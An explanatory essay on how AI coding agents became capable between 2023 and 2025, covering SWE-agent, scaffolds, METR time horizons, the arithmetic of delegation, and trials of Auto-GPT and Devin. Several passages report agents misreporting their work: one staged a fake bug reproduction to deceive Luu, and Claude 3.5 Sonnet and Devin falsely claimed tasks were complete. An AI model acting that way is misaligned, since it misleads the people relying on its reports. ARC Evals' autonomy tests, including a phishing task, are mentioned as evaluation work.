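# Warning signs before AI coding agents became capable, 2023 to 2025

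## What coding agents are, and what had to be predicted

A coding agent is a language model (a program that produces text, including code, by predicting what comes next) run in a loop. It reads files, edits code, and runs commands and tests until it judges the task done. At the start of 2023, almost nobody used one for paid work. SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real issues from Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, came out that October. The best model at the time resolved 1.96% of them, according to *Coding Agents*, an online survey of the field. By the end of 2025, experienced programmers were giving agents work that would have taken them hours themselves, and keeping the code. How much warning of that change there was in the public record depends on what an agent does and which date counts as its arrival.

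### One bug fix, step by step

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the full record of one repair. The agent, also named SWE-agent, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the bug was in requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. A user had reported that when a program passed the word GET to the library as raw bytes, one line of code converted it to the text `b'GET'`, including Python's byte marker and quotation marks. The server expected `GET`, so it returned a 404 error ("not found").

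The agent started with the text of that report and a copy of the repository, the project's folder of code. It searched for a file that the report mentioned, `sessions.py`, found two, and chose the one that wasn't left over from the build process. It opened the 671-line file and saw the first 100 lines. It then searched the file for the function that the report named, found a match at line 428, and went there. It added three lines: a comment, a check for whether the word is in bytes, and a command to decode it if so. To test the change, it wrote and ran a short script that sent a request with GET in bytes, and got back status 200, the code for success. It deleted the script and submitted the fix, having used ten commands in all. The fix passed the tests, which are hidden from the agent.

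The agent didn't follow its instruction to reproduce the bug before changing the code. It confirmed that the script succeeded after the edit, but not that it had failed before. The new lines also duplicate a helper function that the library already had and `sessions.py` imported. The human developers' fix calls the helper instead. Yang and colleagues remark that ignoring such functions could make code harder to maintain.

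This run needed no revision, but many do. While working on pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, the same agent searched for an option whose name begins with two dashes. The search program interpreted the name as one of its own options and returned an error. The agent repeated the search, got the same error, and then searched for the word without the dashes, which led it to the right file. After editing the code, it reran its check, and the missing warning appeared. Yang and colleagues found that from about the fifth step onwards, the most frequent commands in successful runs are those that edit or run code. The median successful run took 12 steps.

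### The scaffold

The model only produces text. The search commands, the file viewer and the means of running a script belong to the scaffold, or harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a request to use a tool, such as listing files or running a command, or a final message to the user. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole thing back. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

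This design has two weak points. The first is that the prompt grows with every step, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one task and run out of room. Scaffolds therefore shorten the earlier text. SWE-agent shrinks all but the last five results to one line each, and Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter substitute. The second weak point is that the model decides when it has finished, and it can be wrong. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench and reported in 2024 that the model often mistook a failed task for a success because it could not see the tests that would grade it.

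Forecasters who watch only the models will miss whatever ability the scaffold adds. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of 300 SWE-bench issues with an ordinary command line and 18% with their purpose-built commands. Scaffolds later got simpler, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Bhati's *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) that the later rise in scores came mainly from scaffolding. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a prompt and two tools, one for commands and one for edits, and beat the previous best score. *Coding Agents* lists a descendant of SWE-agent that solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 issues, with about 100 lines of Python. The loop seems to be necessary, but an elaborate one, which mattered in 2024, became less important as the models improved.

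### Completion, chat and agents

Code completion is the older and simpler use of the same kind of model. GitHub (2021) introduced Copilot as a tool that suggests whole lines or entire functions while the programmer types. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the tool neither runs the code nor receives the result. In chat, the programmer describes a problem, gets a block of code, pastes it in, runs it and reports any error to the model.

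An agent takes over that part of the work, and the human reviews a finished change instead of individual lines. An agent can also correct its mistakes. Course notes from the University of Virginia's *Historical Foundations* explain that a model which answers in one shot has no way to do this, so researchers began to feed it error messages and test results. The idea came well before good products built on it, and early experiments with this kind of self-repair brought smaller gains than people had hoped for.

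The main dates run as follows. Those for Devin, Windsurf and the releases of May 2025 come from *Coding Agents*.

- June 2021: GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot.
- July 2021: Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, presented Codex, the OpenAI model behind Copilot (the later agent reuses the name).
- 2022: AlphaCode reached roughly the middle of the human field in programming contests by generating a large pool of programs and filtering them.
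- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made chat a common way to get code.
- March 2023: Auto-GPT, an open-source program, put GPT-4 in a loop with tools.
- October 2023: SWE-bench set a test on real repositories.
- March 2024: the start-up Cognition Labs announced Devin, which it marketed as an autonomous software engineer.
- May 2024: Yang and colleagues published SWE-agent.
- November 2024: Codeium launched Windsurf, a code editor built around an agent.
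- February 2025: Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that works in the programmer's terminal, as a limited preview.
- April 2025: OpenAI launched Codex CLI, its own terminal agent.
- May 2025: Claude Code left preview, OpenAI added a Codex agent that runs in the cloud, and GitHub announced an agent that takes on an issue and proposes a change for review.

### Dating the event

The event to predict is routine multi-hour agentic coding. It has happened when programmers give agents tasks that would take a skilled person several hours, as an ordinary part of the job, and usually keep the results. Willison, a programmer who blogs about these tools, used Codex CLI to port a library from Python to JavaScript in 4.5 hours of clock time, with as little effort of his own as he could manage. The port would presumably have taken him far longer by hand, and that longer time is the one that counts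 here.

The date when coding agents became capable depends on the measure. Judged by the first products, it could be March 2024, when Devin appeared, or February 2025, when Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced a tool that let developers "delegate substantial engineering tasks" from the terminal. Willison (2025) immediately saw the value of a tool that could both change code and run the tests, because it could iterate. But a product launch doesn't show whether the agent's work is usually worth keeping.

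A measured threshold is less exposed to marketing. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled programmers take. The first model to pass two hours was released in August 2025, and the first to pass four hours in November. The definition gives no reason to prefer either figure, and a model that succeeds half the time on well-specified tasks is some way from completing them routinely.

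Developers' own reports fit the definition most closely because they concern actual work, but they are also the weakest evidence. These reports place the turning point in November or December 2025. Willison (2026) put an "inflection point" in November, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, chose the same month. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, quoted in LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, called the November and December model releases the tipping point. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

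December 2025 is the best date to count back from. Karpathy named that month, and his claim that agents went from not working to working on large tasks is the plainest statement of the event as defined. It is also the first month in which both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were on sale. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) dates the release of Opus 4.5 to 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, although both Willison and Fowler file it under November. "Routine" use also requires that people have had time to try the agents, and Fowler says the Christmas break gave programmers who had been too busy a couple of weeks to do so. Choosing December over November moves the date by one month, which is small compared with the uncertainty in everything else.

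Some people would choose an even earlier date. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, was using agents heavily by the middle or later part of 2025, even though one had earlier deceived him. It gave him a convincing video of a reproduced bug, but he grew suspicious, tried to reproduce the bug by hand, and found that the agent had staged it in a fake browser environment. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, one programmer's account, describes two jumps, one in the summer of 2025 and another in December and January. The writer roughly estimates that agents helped with 20% of the coding effort in August and about 60% after the second jump, which supports a date in early 2026 about as well as one in December. Anyone who takes "routine" to mean routine for the ordinary programmer would choose a still later date, since nearly all of these accounts come from enthusiasts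 who write about their tools.

There is also a case that coding agents are not yet capable. According to *Coding Agents*, whose scores run to early 2026, agents do well on scoped tasks such as fixing a given bug but struggle with open-ended features that need architectural decisions and work over many sessions. They fell far short on a harder benchmark with tasks of one to eight hours or more. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a task. Karpathy and Willison write about jobs that they specified themselves and whose results they could check. If a capable agent must also work out what a vague request means, December 2025 is too early a date.

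### Lead time, and what to ask of a signal

Lead time is the number of months between the day a signal became public, meaning that an outsider could read or try it, and the reference date. SWE-agent, published in May 2024, has a lead time of 19 months, and the preview of Claude Code has 10. Moving the reference date changes every lead time by the same amount, so the ranking of signals stays the same, but an earlier date can rule out some signals. For example, a reference date of February 2025 would exclude Codex CLI, which came out two months later.

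An early signal may still reveal little about what comes later. The Copilot preview came 54 months ahead but contained almost no information about agents that could work alone for hours. We therefore have to ask both when a signal became public and what it implied to a reader who did not know the outcome. For example, Yang and colleagues noticed that SWE-agent usually solved issues quickly and took longer when it failed. Of the issues it solved, 93% were finished before it used up a four-dollar budget. The researchers suspected that more money or more text per attempt would not help much, and a reader in May 2024 could fairly have concluded that long runs were not promising. Within the year, Anthropic reported that many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful runs had taken hundreds of steps. The observation was sound for GPT-4 Turbo, but the natural inference that agents would stay limited to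 short jobs was wrong.

A signal could be right about benchmarks, about usefulness, or about both. The repair in the requests library counts as a complete success on SWE-bench, but a maintainer might well send it back with a note to use the existing function. Anthropic also found solutions that fixed the problem but failed because they did not match the original tests. Even an exact forecast of test scores therefore leaves open whether anyone would want the code.

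## Why steady gains in reliability can look like a sudden arrival

Karpathy remarked that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025, but the models could have improved steadily up to that point. Success on a long task depends on step reliability, the probability that an agent gets one step right or repairs its error before it matters, and small gains per step produce large gains per task. Programmers also delegate a task only once they expect agents to succeed often enough, so a gradual rise in success can change their behaviour suddenly.

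### How small errors compound

If an agent must get every step of an n-step task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. Over 50 steps, a p of 0.95 gives about 8%, 0.99 gives about 61%, and 0.998 gives about 90%. Anyone watching single steps would hardly notice the difference between these agents, since even the worst gets 19 steps in 20 right.

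An agent with a step reliability of 0.95 completes a 12-step task 54% of the time. Twelve steps is the median length of SWE-agent's successful runs. Because small bug fixes take few steps, such an agent would look useful on them even though it would be hopeless at work that takes an afternoon.

In the calculation so far, any mistake makes the whole task fail, but an agent that runs its own code can notice a mistake and fix it. Let e be the probability of a mistake at each step and r the probability that the agent repairs it in time. Each step then leaves an unrepaired mistake with probability e(1 − r), and the probability of success over n steps is [1 − e(1 − r)]^n. In this table, e stays at 5% and only r changes.

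| Mistakes repaired (r) | Step reliability | 12 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 54% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 0.99 | 89% | 61% | 13% |
| 96% | 0.998 | 98% | 90% | 67% |

An agent can therefore go from 8% to 90% on 50-step tasks without making fewer mistakes, and there is some evidence that agents did get better at repair. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, sorted failed runs by cause. A GPT-4 model from 2023 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32. The comparison is rough because o1 was failing on harder tasks, and o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 failures against 8 for GPT-4. Agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback, where r is presumably low.

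Errors can also be corrected from outside the agent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that samples several answers at each step and takes the one that wins a vote. It completed a 20-disk puzzle of over a million steps without an error. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the answers are independent, a best-of-three vote goes wrong about 3 times in 10,000, which raises success over 50 steps from 61% to about 98.5%. The method needs small steps with one right answer each and copies of the model that don't all make the same mistake, conditions that much programming work doesn't meet.

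### A half-life for agents

Nobody can say exactly how many steps a software task has, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured task length by the time a skilled human needs, which METR had already recorded for its tasks. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/H), where H is the 50% time horizon, so the rate halves each time the task gets longer by H. This is the p^n formula with one-minute steps and p = 2^(−1/H).

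Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. If H is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is H × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32H. For 90% success the length is about a seventh of H, and for 99% it is about a seventieth.

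Ord checked the 80% figure against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data. Its 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had measured 15, a difference he considered within the margin of error. He also judged that his curve, with one free parameter, fitted about as well as METR's, which has two. But the data already departed slightly from a constant failure rate, which would make 80% horizons about three times shorter than 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter.

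Ord's May 2025 essay forecast that, if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed hour-long tasks half the time in February 2025, so agents should have managed them 80% of the time by about early 2026. Figures in a March note from METR (2026) on its modelling choices imply that they did, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from that February. The forecast was right because two errors cancelled. Horizons grew much faster than Ord assumed, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was much wider.

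### Claude Opus 4.5 and the 80% horizon

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.322 × 289, or 93 minutes. The measured figure on METR's original suite was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

The gap remains even after allowing for uncertainty in the 50% figure. METR (2026), a January note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, gives a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and even the bottom of that range implies 35 minutes, which is more than 27. The 27-minute figure is also uncertain, and seems to be 42 minutes on METR's newer suite, according to a METR author's reply to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026). That is still less than half the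 prediction.

The most likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If every attempt had an even chance of success, as the half-life formula implies, six attempts would all succeed on only about one task in 64.

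Mixing tasks with different failure rates widens the gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons, even if the failure rate on each task is constant. For example, if an agent's half-life were one hour on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half, its overall 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 15 minutes and its 80% horizon about 41 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be 0.21, instead of the 0.32 expected if all tasks had the same constant failure rate. Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote in 2025.

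Another explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for how the failure rate changes over time. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and anything lower means a falling one. The parameter was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With the parameter at 0.6, which he considers typical, the prediction for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44.

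*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce exactly the same curve, even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish such a mixture from a failure rate that falls as the agent works, because the rate at which two attempts both succeed reveals how much of the variation lies between tasks. In METR's records of individual runs, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate, and for the five strongest models in the original suite the evidence pointed toward a rising one. These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and on the newer suite they also depend on whether METR timed humans on a task or estimated the time. The curve's poor fit therefore counts against a single half-life for all tasks, but it doesn't show that agents grow steadier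 as they work.

Some of the gap also comes from how METR draws its curve. It fits a midpoint and a slope, then reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off the result. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. In METR's March note, counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6 cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Moss modelled the difficulty of each task explicitly and, for what appears to be Opus 4.5, got an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on a task of average difficulty for its length and about 5 minutes on one picked at random. Estimates of the 99% horizon are even less certain. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives one that is a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data can't show which curve is right.

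By METR's estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete nearly five-hour tasks half the time, but it was 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about half an hour, much like earlier models. A forecaster who required 80% reliability would have seen almost no progress in the same weeks that programmers reported a sharp change. Whether 80% was the right threshold depends on how serious a failure would be.

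### When delegating pays

Suppose that a failed attempt means doing the task yourself. Let T be the time the task takes by hand, c the time to write the prompt, v the time to review the result, and P the probability that the agent completes the whole task. Delegating costs c + v every time, plus T whenever the agent fails, so the expected time is c + v + (1 − P)T. This is less than T when

P > (c + v) / T.

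In a hypothetical example, a task takes four hours by hand, while delegating it to an agent takes 15 minutes of prompting and 45 minutes of review. If the person does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, delegating saves time on average only when the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time (60/240). At a 20% success rate, delegating takes 252 minutes on average, compared with 240 by hand. At 50% it takes 180 minutes, and at 80% it takes 108.

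*The Futzing Fraction* (Glyph, 2025) instead assumes that the user keeps prompting until the agent gets the task right. The user then expects to spend (c + v)/P, to which Glyph adds waiting time and the price of the tool. The break-even point is the same, but retrying saves more time above it. In his example, each attempt at a 45-minute task takes 11 minutes of the user's time, so delegating saves time if success takes four attempts on average but loses time if it takes five. Retrying only works if each new attempt has a fresh chance of success, but GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon. Glyph also warns that people overestimate P and underestimate review time, because one spectacular success is easier to remember than a string of wasted ten-minute attempts.

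The rule can also be applied to measurements from outside programming. *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional tasks from the wider economy. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) restates its data: an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt, which puts the threshold at 27%. Graders judged GPT-5's work at least as good as the expert's 39% of the time. That is modestly above the threshold, and a single attempt followed by human rework made the job only 1.12 times faster.

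Both thresholds are far below 80%. When a programmer can easily check the result, the 50% horizon is a better guide than the 80% horizon to which tasks are worth delegating. This may be why use could change while the 80% horizon barely moved. When mistakes are harmful and hard to spot, delegating requires a much higher success rate. According to METR's January note, some tasks need a rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

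### From a smooth rise to an abrupt change

In the next table, the 50% horizon doubles at a steady pace, and the half-life formula gives the success rate on the same four-hour task.

| 50% horizon | Success on the task | Expected time if delegated | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.4% | 299 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 1 hour | 6% | 285 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 2 hours | 25% | 240 minutes | 240 minutes |
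| 4 hours | 50% | 180 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 8 hours | 71% | 130 minutes | 240 minutes |

The first doubling multiplies the success rate by sixteen, but the task is still quicker by hand. A programmer who knew these numbers would delegate none of these tasks until the horizon passed two hours, and then all of them. For a 50-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 0.972 to 0.974 is enough to reverse the decision.

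The date of the switch depends heavily on review time. If review took 45 minutes, the switch would have come in August 2025, when the first model passed two hours on METR's measure. If review took 1 hour 45 minutes, the threshold would be 50%, and no model reached the four hours needed to meet it until November.

Thresholds differ between people and tasks, which should spread the change over months, but other factors make it more sudden. A new model raises P on many kinds of task on the same day for everyone who has access. And a programmer who tried an agent when P was 6% and gave up has little reason to try again until colleagues report success, by which time P may be well past the programmer's threshold.

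Variation in task difficulty can make the shift look less sudden. Someone who learns which tasks an agent always solves can delegate those long before its average success rate would justify delegating everything, so practised users probably changed their habits earlier and more gradually than everyone else.

### Missed defects and the cost of review

The rule also assumes that review catches every failure. Lijo instead accounts for the time spent on defects that slip through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

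He also finds a second threshold, a defect rate below which checking is no longer worth the time. In his example, a defect takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair, and 600 to fix if missed, so checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of the agent's drafts are defective. To establish with 95% confidence that an agent is better than that, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no defects. A user who skips the audit and believes the agent is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of visible time per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Programmers could therefore switch abruptly from reading everything to reading nothing because their confidence rose, with no change in the agents.

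Review time also limits the gain once delegating saves time. In the four-hour illustration, even a perfect agent leaves an hour of prompting and review, so the work can't go more than four times faster. Lijo puts the ceiling for GPT-5 on the GDPval tasks at 3.6 times. Review may also get harder as agents improve, since METR, in its January note, expects more capable agents to fail in more complex ways that take more human labour to sort out.

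These examples leave out two benefits of delegation. A failed attempt can leave usable code behind, and the programmer can do other work while the agent runs. But the examples also leave out the difficulty of messier work, which probably matters more. P comes from self-contained tasks with automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

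## Early agents and the first independent tests

Until 2024, most of the public evidence about agents came from demonstrations of one successful run. A demonstration can show that an agent is able to finish a task, but deciding whether to delegate requires knowing how likely it is to finish the next one. Estimating that chance requires counting failures too, and the few people who counted them before 2025 found that agents failed most of the time.

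### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a software company in Edinburgh, put Auto-GPT on GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that several people were soon using such programs to write, test and debug software without help. He does not say how many attempts failed.

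The user gave Auto-GPT a goal. At each step, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search or code to run. Once the user approved the command, the program ran it and prompted GPT-4 for the next step. In an example from *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), the goal was to build a to-do list website. GPT-4's first command was a Google search for the latest version of the web framework, and under "criticism" it wrote "None".

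Auto-GPT collected 44,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks, in seven days. Users began complaining just as quickly. Xiao cited users who had left it running overnight and found it still stuck in a loop, and Analytics India Magazine carried similar reports, possibly about the same cases. The agent also lost track of its task. TechTarget gives the example of an agent that researches waterproof shoes and ends up looking only at shoelaces. Nobody measured how often these failures happened.

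Failed attempts were also expensive. Xiao estimated that a small task in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* took about 50 steps at $0.288 each, or $14.40. He assumed that every step used all the text GPT-4 could take in, so the true cost was probably lower. The guide that came with the software contained more modest claims than the program's admirers made. It lists as a limitation that the program will probably not perform well in complex business settings and adds, "if it actually does, please share your results!"

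BabyAGI, the other famous agent of that spring, could do even less. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, told Fast Company Middle East that he modelled it on his own working day, in which he did the first thing on his list, added new tasks and then reordered the list. One call to GPT-4 carried out a task, another created new tasks and a third ranked them. But Kahn noted that Nakajima's original version only wrote text about each task, without acting on it. Developers at LangChain, whose software links prompts together, added tools so that it could act. LangChain's documentation page *BabyAGI* warns that without tools the program produces a list of tasks but no concrete results. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

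Auto-GPT's loop was close to the one Codex uses now, so the idea was public by March 2023. Auto-GPT lacked a model that could detect when a command had failed and try something else.

### Twelve tasks, one attempt each

ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested agents on a fixed list of 12 tasks instead of relying on anecdotes. *ARC Evals new report* (Barnes, 2023) had made the results public by 4 August 2023. The group built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each agent one attempt at each task, to find out how close such agents were to acquiring money and computers, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. Some tasks were simple lookups and one was a phishing attack on a volunteer, but several were software jobs, such as writing another agent or installing an open-source language model on a rented server.

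In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed 3. Only four of the 12 tasks, all of them short, were completed by any agent: finding a password in a file system, listing the BBC's most-read articles, looking up an election figure on Wikipedia and making a phone call through an online service.

The tests in *ARC Evals new report* allowed no human help, although in earlier rounds people had stepped in to fix problems that seemed trivial. Replying to readers, the researchers wrote that agents could get quite close to finishing a task and then fail on something very small. One reader had asked ChatGPT to write a script for counting the dogs in a picture, a task that none of the four agents completed, and got a reasonable count by only pasting the error messages back. The reader thought it more important to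 ask whether any agent could ever do a task, given a few tries and some help. That is a sensible question, but a user deciding whether to walk away from the computer needs to know whether the agent can finish the task without help.

*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a separate GPT-4 agent built by a programmer, who could edit each command before it ran. This help made surprisingly little difference. The agent completed the same four tasks and also set up a Bitcoin wallet. On the dog picture, it sometimes called the right image-recognition service but misread the reply as one dog instead of three. It stalled on the larger software jobs. It rented a server but never ran a successful command there, and the agent it wrote was too crude to work. Two scaffolds built by different people failed at about the same level of difficulty, which suggests that GPT-4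 was the limiting factor.

The researchers wrote that their agents didn't show everything the models could do, and that the results gave no good assurance about the next generation. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, which had extra training to make it more helpful and harmless, completed three more tasks than an early version, a small piece of evidence that ability could rise with little effort. The researchers were less hopeful about loops, which seemed to them unlikely to improve predictably as models grew.

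### Devin and the Upwork video

Cognition Labs raised expectations much further in March 2024 when it announced Devin, an agent that it said could carry out engineering work "requiring thousands of decisions" and fix its own mistakes. The launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), supported this with a score of 13.86% on a random quarter of SWE-bench and a series of short videos. Cognition also claimed that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews at AI companies, according to The Daily Star's *Meet Devin, the AI software engineer* (2024).

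The video that drew the most attention showed Devin working on a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Devin wrote and debugged code to run a computer-vision model, sampled the output and compiled a report. Wu presented this as a real job that Devin could do. He didn't reproduce the customer's request, or say how many jobs Devin had tried or whether the customer had accepted the work.

Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, criticized Cognition's video of Devin the following month. He argued that the customer had asked for instructions on running the model on a cloud server, which Devin didn't deliver, and that some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in code it had written itself. If he was right, Devin got the program working but didn't do the job the customer had asked for. The video could have been misleading even if nothing in it was faked, because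 Cognition chose the task, defined success and picked which run to show.

When the AI company Answer.AI tried Devin, its first task was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into Google Sheets. Devin read the documentation for both services, guided the user through the account settings and produced a correct spreadsheet. The task took about an hour but only a few minutes of the user's time. A colleague then used Devin to build a tracker of planetary positions, working entirely from his phone. Either run would have made an honest and impressive video, but in these tests the people who wanted the results set the tasks, used the output and published what happened next.

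### Devin's results over 30 tasks

Most outsiders couldn't check Cognition's claims for nine months, because Devin had a waiting list until it opened to the public in December 2024. An engineer at Liquid AI, another AI company, subscribed on the first day and reported the results in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully succeeded on one of ten tasks and partly on another, for $212 in usage. The full success was on the simplest task, writing a stand-in database client for tests, and the engineer merged the code without changes.

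Answer.AI published a longer record, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, in January 2025. Its team gave Devin 20 tasks and described every one.

| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

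Devin succeeded at its first two tasks but at only one of the remaining 18, so a test that stopped after two would have overstated its ability. The third success was a research note on building a chatbot, which the user counted even though its code wasn't entirely correct.

With only 20 tasks, a success rate of 15% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, even if the tasks were a random draw from the work Answer.AI might give an agent. They weren't, and some were unfair to Devin. One asked it to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service doesn't support. Others relied on nbdev, Answer.AI's own unusual system for writing software in notebooks. Still, the two trials had similar results, with 4 full successes in 30 tasks between them, or 13%. That is close to the SWE-bench score in the launch post, although the match is partly luck because the tasks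 were so different.

One Answer.AI programmer spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a check for conflicting data, then gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. At a 15% success rate, using Devin for that job would save time on average only if prompting and review took under 14 minutes. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, so it couldn't raise that rate by choosing tasks better. Johno Whitaker, one of the testers, saw no niche for Devin because the tasks it could do were small enough that he was faster doing them himself, and he expected it to fail on larger ones that might have saved him time.

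The same team did better with Cursor, a code editor in which the programmer directs the model step by step. After abandoning Devin's attempt to send test data to a monitoring service, they finished the job in Cursor. Hamel Husain, another tester, had no trouble getting Cursor to work with the company's internal tools, because he could guide it as it worked. By late 2024, the models could evidently do many of the individual steps if a human caught the errors. Agents failed because they couldn't catch enough of those errors on their own.

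### Which failures went away

Three complaints recur in these accounts: agents looped, lost track of the task and reported success when they had failed. Only looping has clearly become rarer. METR's later analysis of failed runs found far fewer cases of agents stuck repeating themselves with o1 than with the 2023 version of GPT-4. ARC Evals had doubted that looping would improve predictably. It was the most useful complaint to watch, because an agent in a loop has stopped repairing its mistakes. In Answer.AI's trial, Devin still got stuck trying to parse Google Scholar pages. It also spent more than a day on the impossible deployment, inventing features that the hosting service didn't have.

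There is less evidence on lost context. Auto-GPT stored its history in a special database and searched it for relevant passages, which Xiao considered overkill. By late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was finishing runs of hundreds of steps, which would be hard for an agent that kept forgetting its goal. Several of Devin's failures seem to have had a different cause, since the information was available and Devin didn't use it. In one project, it added a text-processing package when the code already used another one for the same purpose.

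False claims of completion lasted longest. Answer.AI's tester received a colour theme that looked right, then found that it did nothing and the colours came from the default settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made false claims of completion on SWE-bench, as did the agent that staged a bug reproduction for Luu. Agents became worth using before this problem was solved, probably because a programmer who checks the result can tolerate it. Answer.AI's other frequent complaint was needlessly complicated code, which a hidden test also wouldn't catch.

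### What a careful reader could have inferred

In August 2023, a reader of the ARC Evals results could have concluded that agents handled short computer tasks but failed at software projects. GPT-4 completed three more tasks after a little more training, which was a reason to expect improvement, but the test couldn't measure how fast agents were improving because it had only 12 tasks, scored mostly as pass or fail. The researchers knew this, and their announcement suggested testing agents on a larger set of tasks and extrapolating progress over time, which METR eventually did.

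When Devin launched in March 2024, the company's own number implied about six failures in every seven attempts. The videos added little to that, and outsiders without early access couldn't test the claims until December 2024. Most people could therefore read the claims 21 months before December 2025, but could check them only 12 months before.

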